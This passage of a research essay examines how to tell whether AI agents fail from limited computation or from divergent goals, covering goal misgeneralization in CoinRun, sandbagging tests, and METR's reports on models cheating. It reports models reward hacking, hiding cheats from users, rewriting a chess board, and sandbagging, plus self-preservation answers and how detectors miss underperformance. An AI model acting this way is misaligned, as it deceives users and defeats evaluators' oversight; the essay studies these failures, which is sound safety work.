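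One could still call this habit a small preference for safety. Sandmann and colleagues don't know exactly how the network implements it, and they measured safety with hand-written formulas from another chess program. But nothing in their results suggests that the network uses its look-ahead to find safe positions, as it should if it were planning for safety. The case also shows that the three explanations can mix, since one part of a network can calculate towards a win while another reacts by habit.

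More search also made Leela solve these puzzles. But this isn't a clean case of the added-computation test, because the search is scored on winning.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

A language model can use more computation through best-of-many sampling, by generating many answers and keeping the one it rates highest. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the term *sharpening* for any process that shifts a model towards answers it rates more highly, and *self-reward* for the rating. One natural self-reward is the probability the model gives to a whole answer.

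A model that writes one word at a time can miss its most probable answer. Suppose it gives the first word "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. After "yes", it is split evenly between three continuations, so each full answer has a probability of 0.2. After "no", only one continuation is possible, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. If the model always writes the most probable next word, it begins with "yes" and ends up with an answer half as probable as the best one. Comparing whole answers fixes this but takes more computation, and there are far too many possible long answers to compare them all. A developer can also train the model to give the selected answers directly, which moves much of the extra computation into training, as when a Go network is trained on the results of its search.

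*Self-Improvement in Language Models* argues that models often have "hidden knowledge", meaning that their self-reward tracks the quality of an answer, but answers with a high self-reward are hard to generate. Such a model resembles a bounded optimizer, because its ordinary output doesn't fully use its ability to evaluate answers.

But the gain alone doesn't show that the model has a goal. A high probability means that an answer is typical of what the model would write. Sharpening therefore improves a model that learned mostly good answers, even if the model is only a bundle of habits, and it should make a model that learned to flatter people do so more reliably.

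### When stronger selection makes answers worse

A fall in quality is no easier to interpret. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are right, and that the scorer ranks every right answer above nearly every wrong one. One answer in 1,000, however, is wrong in a way that the scorer rates above everything else. The chance that the selected answer is right is then:

| Answers sampled | Selected answer is right |
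|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

The misleading answer almost never appears among ten samples, but it almost always appears among 3,000, and the scorer picks it. The self-reward of the selected answer keeps rising as the number of samples grows. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with the simulated robots, where extra optimization found actions that the value estimate overrated.

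This scorer is right about almost every answer, so the fall is weak evidence that it aims at something other than correct answers. One could check by comparing the selected answers. If they exploit an error, they should share whatever misleads the scorer, and a second scorer with different weaknesses should reject many of them. Answers that serve a divergent goal should lead to the same unintended outcome, even when they look different.

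### Longer reasoning

Longer written reasoning often helps. Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where longer reasoning worsens performance, using models current in mid-2025.

They varied the length in two ways. In one set of experiments, they asked for more or less reasoning, or turned reasoning off. In the other, they took five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Only the first comes close to the added-computation test, because in the second an answer may be long because the model was already unsure. The first is still imperfect, because asking the model to think harder also changes the prompt.

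One task is to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. When irrelevant computer code replaced the probabilities, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with more reasoning. On the probability version with five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1 was right in 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest.

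The written reasoning suggests that this happened because the models tried to use every piece of information in the question, and returned to the irrelevant parts after considering the simple answer. They also mistook simple questions for familiar puzzles. For example, one question uses the wording of the birthday paradox, a well-known problem about shared birthdays, but asks only how many rooms there are. The models often began to work on the paradox. Adding distractors to such questions tended to raise accuracy, apparently because the famous puzzle became harder to recognise.

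A third task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, but with more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on them and more on sleep and stress. Showing it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this. The first method gave mixed results on logic puzzles. Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered as its budget grew, and o3 improved on the largest puzzles, which were also the only ones without distracting clues.

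A divergent goal explains these results poorly, because it is hard to name an outcome that a model would pursue by miscounting two fruits, or would stop pursuing after seeing a few examples of grades. The models seem to have lost track of a goal that they could pursue well in a shorter answer. The tasks are also unrepresentative by design, and Gema and colleagues found that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high when models reasoned for longer.

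Training can sometimes stop longer reasoning from lowering accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studies language models that take sound as input. Longer reasoning made an untrained model's accuracy collapse, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave unstable results. After training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, reached with only 35 to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning. This suggests that the untrained model's accuracy fell because it reasoned poorly, which better training could fix. The result doesn't count as the added-computation test, though, because the training changed the network.

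### Where the goals need different actions

An improvement in the intended outcome doesn't show which goal the agent has if a divergent goal would call for the same actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a coin at the end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the end and often missed the coin. On the original levels, extra computation that helped the agent get past obstacles would have raised its score whether it was heading for the coin or the end of the level.

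The two goals predict different results on levels where the coin has been moved. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that an agent planning with a biased internal measure of reward will plan more competently towards the wrong goal as its model of the world improves. More planning time should have a similar effect.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) carries out parts of such a test. It uses levels where the two goals call for different behavior and scores each policy on both. In one environment, a mouse should reach a piece of cheese, and a second score records whether it reaches the corner instead. In another, the mouse needs keys to open chests. The levels that separate these goals have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake. The experiments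 varied the training, not the computation available to a finished policy. No published study seems to have added computation to a fixed agent on such levels.

*Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025) tests an agent that goes through imagined trials before it acts. The researchers kept the agent fixed and changed only the reward it received in those trials when an "angel" killed a "zombie". When this reward was negative, the agent was less likely to open the angels' door in the real trial, though it still did so sometimes. This is direct evidence that the agent's thinking serves the reward it experiences while thinking. The test worked because the researchers could set that reward, which nobody can do for an agent whose goal is unknown.

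A questionnaire is the closest thing to a test with conflicting goals in language models. Gema and colleagues asked models about self-preservation, including how they would feel about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed between 71% and 72% for DeepSeek R1.

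The result for Sonnet 4 is weak evidence that the model had a goal of continuing to run. It fits a model that had this goal and needed time to act on it, but it consists of statements, not actions. Without reasoning, the model tended to deny having any such preference, while its longer answers contained more emotional language and often questioned whether the preference was real. It may have drifted into a style of writing about inner life, much as other models drifted into famous puzzles. On the other safety questions, most trends were flat or noisy. The finding is still a good reason to test models with both short and long reasoning.

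The Sokoban network would suit a proper test, because researchers know how to give it more time to compute and how to read its plans. They could train it on levels where every target lies along the top wall, then test it on levels where the targets lie elsewhere. In training, it might learn either to push boxes onto targets or to push them to the top wall. These goals would conflict sharply in the test levels, because the player can't pull boxes and so can never move one away from a wall.

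The researchers would run the same network with 0, 2, 6 and 16 thinking steps, and count the boxes on targets and the boxes at the top wall. If the network aims for the targets but lacks time, more steps should put more boxes on targets and fewer at the wall. If it aims for the wall, more steps should put more boxes there. If it runs on habits, neither count should change steadily as steps are added.

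Three checks would make the result easier to trust. A probe should confirm that the network represents where the targets are, since a network that doesn't detect a moved target can't aim for it. A second network, trained with targets all over the board, would show whether thinking steps help on these levels at all. Some levels should also need only one push, because a network that pushes a box to the wall when the target is one square away in another direction is not short of computation in any ordinary sense.

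## Divergent goals that look like limited ability

A Sokoban network that aimed for the top wall would fail most levels with targets elsewhere, and judged by its score alone, it would look like a weak player. An agent can also behave well only because it is too limited to pursue a divergent goal effectively, or it can deliberately do badly on a test. The evidence of limited computation would differ in each of these cases.

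### Missing the coin

**Goal misgeneralization** is a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward there, because it appears to pursue something else. The best-known example is the moved-coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which used the simple video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally still went to the right-hand end.

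A lack of ability looks different in the same game. The conference slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* give the example of changing the image contrast, which corrupts what the agent sees. An agent that can't play dies or gets stuck before it reaches the coin or the end.

The agent's score can hide this difference, because a player that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way and can score as well as a mediocre coin collector. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and the study's baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The extra 3.63 points may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

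Perhaps the agent is pursuing the coin but can't work out how to get it. Extra thinking time can't test this, because these networks have no memory. Changing the training levels is more informative. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, agents did much better at getting moved coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, then trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. That agent could get coins placed anywhere. This kind of network can therefore detect a moved coin and reach it, so a shortage of computation is a poor explanation for the original agent's failure.

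It is less clear that the agent has a goal, since "keep moving right" could also be a habit. To see what it was heading for, the researchers built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time, still moving right. But the network's value estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was present had no discernible effect on the estimate. Training had therefore given the policy and the value estimate different substitutes for the coin. A search that scored positions with this value estimate would probably have made the agent stop at the wall, which is neither what the designers wanted nor what the policy did alone.

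Under the paper's formal definition, an agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward but a goal still explains its moves better than a list of inputs and outputs does. This comparison comes from Orseau and colleagues. It would take far too much computation in CoinRun, so the researchers tried it on a small grid. One policy walked to where its goal square used to be, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. Another had memorized a route and got stuck when it started from a different square, and the method gave a 7% probability that it was pursuing a goal. The researchers designed these examples to be clear, so harder cases remain untested.

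### Good behaviour that depends on a mistake

An agent's limits can also hide a divergent goal. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent **suboptimality aligned** if it has a divergent goal but behaves well because of a flaw in how it pursues that goal. The flaw may be too little computation, bad reasoning or missing information. Training rewards what the agent does, so it can reinforce a mistake that happens to produce the right behaviour.

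Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, so it cleans the room well and earns a high score. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, it no longer has a reason to clean. They also describe an agent with two ways of reaching its goal, a simple one that suits its designers and a complicated one that doesn't. The agent knows only the simple way at first, so it behaves well until it has run long enough to work out the complicated one.

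Something similar could happen in Go. Suppose a policy aims at captures but reads only two moves ahead. It takes weak groups as soon as it can, captures 20 stones per game and wins 60% of its games. With more computation, it discovers that it can leave a weak group alone, let the opponent add stones to it and try to capture the larger group later. It now captures 30 stones per game but wins only 45% of the time, because some of the groups escape. If the policy's own goal serves as the scorer, then

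V_G(A⁺) < V_G(A),

so the amplified version does worse at the intended goal than the policy itself.

The fall in wins could also come from bad reasoning, so the rise in captured stones matters just as much here. New information, such as where the dirt goes, would test the cleaning robot better than extra computation would. After learning this, a robot whose goal was a clean room would keep cleaning, while one whose goal was for less stuff to exist would stop.

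Until someone runs such a test, there may be no loss to investigate. A robot with the right goal and sound reasoning would clean the room in the same way, so different pairs of planner and reward again predict the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, and nobody knows how often training produces such agents.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

An agent may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call **sandbagging** when it happens on a test of ability. Psychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be faking an impairment. One of their tests uses questions with two possible answers, so someone who is guessing gets about half right. On 100 such questions, a guesser has only about 1 chance in 25,000 of getting 30 or fewer right, so a person who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

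False beliefs could still explain a score below chance. Someone who has learned a rule backwards will repeatedly answer wrong, much as KataGo repeatedly misjudges its rings of stones. The questions therefore need to be varied enough that no single misunderstanding affects most of them. The method also misses many people who are faking, because few of them score below chance.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this idea to three small language models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each question had ten options, so a guesser would score 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then with an instruction to underperform. The score did not fall significantly below 10% in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject. The lowest was 15.6%, for Llama in law.

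Qwen and Phi mostly didn't follow the instruction, and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama's answers changed more, but they shifted towards the middle of the list rather than away from the correct answers. It chose option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. In physics, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points on questions where E was correct.

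Cacioli also told the models to pick the answer they thought least likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy in economics then fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%. These two models could evidently identify many right answers and avoid them, but they didn't when given only a general request to do badly. Llama's accuracy stayed above 10% in every subject even under the more specific instruction.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up, rotated each question's options to test whether their original order had caused Llama's preference for E and F. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, even though E now held different answers. When prompted to underperform, it got 72.1% of the questions right if the correct answer was at E, but only 4.3% if it was at A.

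Llama chose E for about half of all questions but for 72.1% of those where E was correct, which suggests that knowing the answer still made it more likely to choose it. Someone who tested Llama only on questions with the answer at A, where the figure is well below chance, might instead conclude that it was avoiding right answers.

A planned check of individual questions was inconclusive. Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation on 37.3% of them, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for a fixed preference. The pattern is clear only in the overall distribution of letters. Cacioli suggests using that distribution to detect underperformance, but it changed in this way in only one model, and other unusual prompts might have the same effect on a model that is doing its best. Cacioli also cites UK auditing games, in which methods based on accuracy alone failed to detect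 models trained to underperform.

### A statistical test on a simulated agent

Another approach is to work out what a capable agent would do if it were holding back, and compare that with what an incompetent one would do. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) does this for a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs.

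Their simulated agent faces 50 tests of dangerous abilities, where more dangerous responses earn higher scores. It seeks high scores and chooses among five actions whose average scores range from 2.4 to 78.4. If its total reaches a safety limit, the evaluators stop it and it earns nothing more. If the total stays below the limit, the agent can then act freely for a further period. Its best plan is therefore often to choose lower-scoring actions during the tests, even though it can identify the highest-scoring one.

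For a sequence of scores r, the test compares f₀(r), the probability of those scores if the agent follows this plan, with f₁(r), their probability if it always takes the weakest action. The ratio f₁(r)/f₀(r) shows which explanation fits the scores better. The strongest action earns the top score of 90 75% of the time and the weakest 1% of the time, so a single 90 is 75 times as probable after the strongest action. A few scores of 90 would be enough to decide between the two explanations.

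The test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly when the limit was 500 points. It was almost useless when the limit was 100 points and the agent had 100 further steps after the evaluation, because both accounts then predict nearly the same scores. Dyer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could make sandbagging easier to detect by hiding from the agent how strict the limit is and how long it could act freely afterwards.

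These conditions are ideal because the researchers knew the agent's goal, assumed that it planned perfectly and modelled incompetence as always choosing the weakest action. A real model with limited ability would make more varied mistakes, and some of them could resemble deliberate restraint. The test has not been tried on a real model whose goal is unknown, and the result would depend on how well someone had guessed what incompetence and deliberate restraint would each look like.

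### When the prompt supplies the goal

Even convincing evidence that a model underperformed deliberately may reveal nothing about its own goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that many experiments instruct or train a model to underperform and then observe that it does. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it tends to do so unprompted. A simpler explanation is that models usually follow instructions. In Cacioli's experiments, too, Llama did roughly what the prompt asked.

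In a less direct experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, the prompt gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research. The model then learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. It scored lower than it did without this information, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. Nobody had told it to give wrong answers, so the result is better evidence that a model can work out when underperforming would serve a goal, although the goal itself still came from the prompt.

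One way to test such results is to keep the conflicting instructions but change the story around them. Summerfield and colleagues describe a model that has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers between the desserts as often as a model in a more sinister story wavers between its instructions, the conflict is enough to explain the behaviour.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticize a study of language models playing chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The study counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. They object that the model may simply have made a bad move. They do accept the hacking claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games. Rewriting the board takes some skill and leads directly to a win, so it is much harder to explain as poor chess.

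### One model with three time horizons

Cheating also makes a model's ability difficult to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

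The estimate depends on what one does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

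The results vary so much because the success rate depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those attempts are discarded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Since the time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, these tasks are beyond the model's time horizon by the first method and within it by the other two.

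The lowest figure is the most useful for someone who needs the work done properly, but it may underestimate what the model could do. The highest counts finding a loophole as solving the task. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the tasks on which a model cheats may be unusually hard for it. A better test would be to close the loopholes and run the same tasks again.

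METR concludes from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### What models know when they cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that misunderstanding the task does not explain why earlier models exploited loopholes. The models showed awareness that their behaviour went against the user's intentions, and they rejected the same strategies when asked about them. METR had also tested the tasks on people to make sure the instructions were clear.

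*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports 467 episodes of cheating by five models on programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. In 454 of them (97%), two judges agreed that the model's written reasoning recognised the conflict. In 34% of episodes the model called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether someone might notice. It told the user at least part of what it had done in 55% of episodes. In another 34%, it recognised the conflict but didn't disclose what it had done. The paper describes this part of its analysis as exploratory.

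These results make a simple misunderstanding unlikely in most of the episodes. They show less clearly what the models were aiming for. A model can recognise that a test contradicts the specification without knowing which of the two the user cares about, and a model that reports the contradiction may be trying to help. Episodes where a model called its approach cheating or kept quiet about it are stronger evidence of a divergent goal, such as passing the test by any means. But a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what led to its choice, and METR notes that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats.

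A shortage of ability may also trigger the cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, used everyday stories that contained no cheating to find a signal inside three open-weight models that a task is going badly. On difficult or impossible programming tasks, the signal rose in the steps before a model cheated. Qwen3.6-27B cheated less when the researchers moderately reduced the signal, but it began to read failing tests as passing when they reduced it further.

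In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures, so in that model it may reflect only task difficulty. But if failure leads some models to cheat, greater ability could stop them from cheating on a given set of tasks without removing their tendency to cheat. The developers would think they had fixed the problem, and the cheating would return when the tasks got harder.

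### The costs of a wrong diagnosis

No study seems to have measured how much harm it does to confuse limited computation with a divergent goal, but simple cases show how each mistake leads to the wrong remedy. In the mixed set of Go positions discussed earlier, capturing wins in 80% of positions and not capturing wins in the other 20%. A policy that captures 95% of the time wins 77% of these games.

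Suppose the policy aims to win but can't read far enough to see which captures lose. Its developers wrongly conclude that it values captures for their own sake, so they change the reward to penalize capturing. If the penalty is strong enough to stop the policy from capturing at all, its win rate drops to 20%. A milder penalty would do less harm but wouldn't help the policy read any further. The policy may also learn from the new reward to avoid winning captures, which would be a real divergent goal.

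A false alarm about a more capable system could also lead its developers to delay or restrict something useful, and repeated false alarms could make later warnings less credible. Summerfield and colleagues call for more rigorous research on scheming because they think the risks should be taken seriously. They also note that such research can influence policy.

Now suppose the policy does aim at captures, and its developers attribute its losses to limited computation. They give it a larger network and more training on similar positions. It learns to find every capture, and its win rate in these positions rises from 77% to 80%. This seems to confirm their diagnosis. But if the policy later faces positions where capturing wins only 20% of the time, finding every capture lowers its win rate from 23% to 20%.

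The consequences can be worse if the agent's limits were hiding its goal. A suboptimality-aligned agent behaves well because of a mistake, and more computation could remove that mistake. If an agent is deliberately underperforming, a developer who takes its score as a measure of its ability may release it with too few safeguards.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to cause extremely bad outcomes, while incompetence leads only to accidents. Accidents can also be serious if a system controls dangerous equipment, but they tend to become rarer as ability increases, while the harm from a wrong goal can grow.

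The difference in costs affects how much evidence a developer needs before acting. Let p be the probability that the goal diverges, C_L the cost of treating a limited agent as one with a divergent goal, and C_D the cost of the opposite mistake. Treating the goal as divergent has the lower expected cost if

p · C_D > (1 − p) · C_L, or equivalently p > C_L / (C_L + C_D).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If overlooking a divergent goal is 19 times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 5%. A threshold that low makes it reasonable to investigate and take precautions on fairly weak evidence, but it doesn't make a divergent goal the more likely explanation.

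Some remedies are useful even before we know whether a policy has a divergent goal or limited ability. If a Go policy's goal is to capture stones, the remedy is to add training positions in which captures lose. Those positions could also help a policy whose goal is to win learn which captures to avoid. In CoinRun, changing just 2% of the training levels made a large difference.

A remedy is harder to verify in a system that can hide its behaviour. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious ones. METR might be more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to evade detection. It also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could push the model to conceal its intentions.
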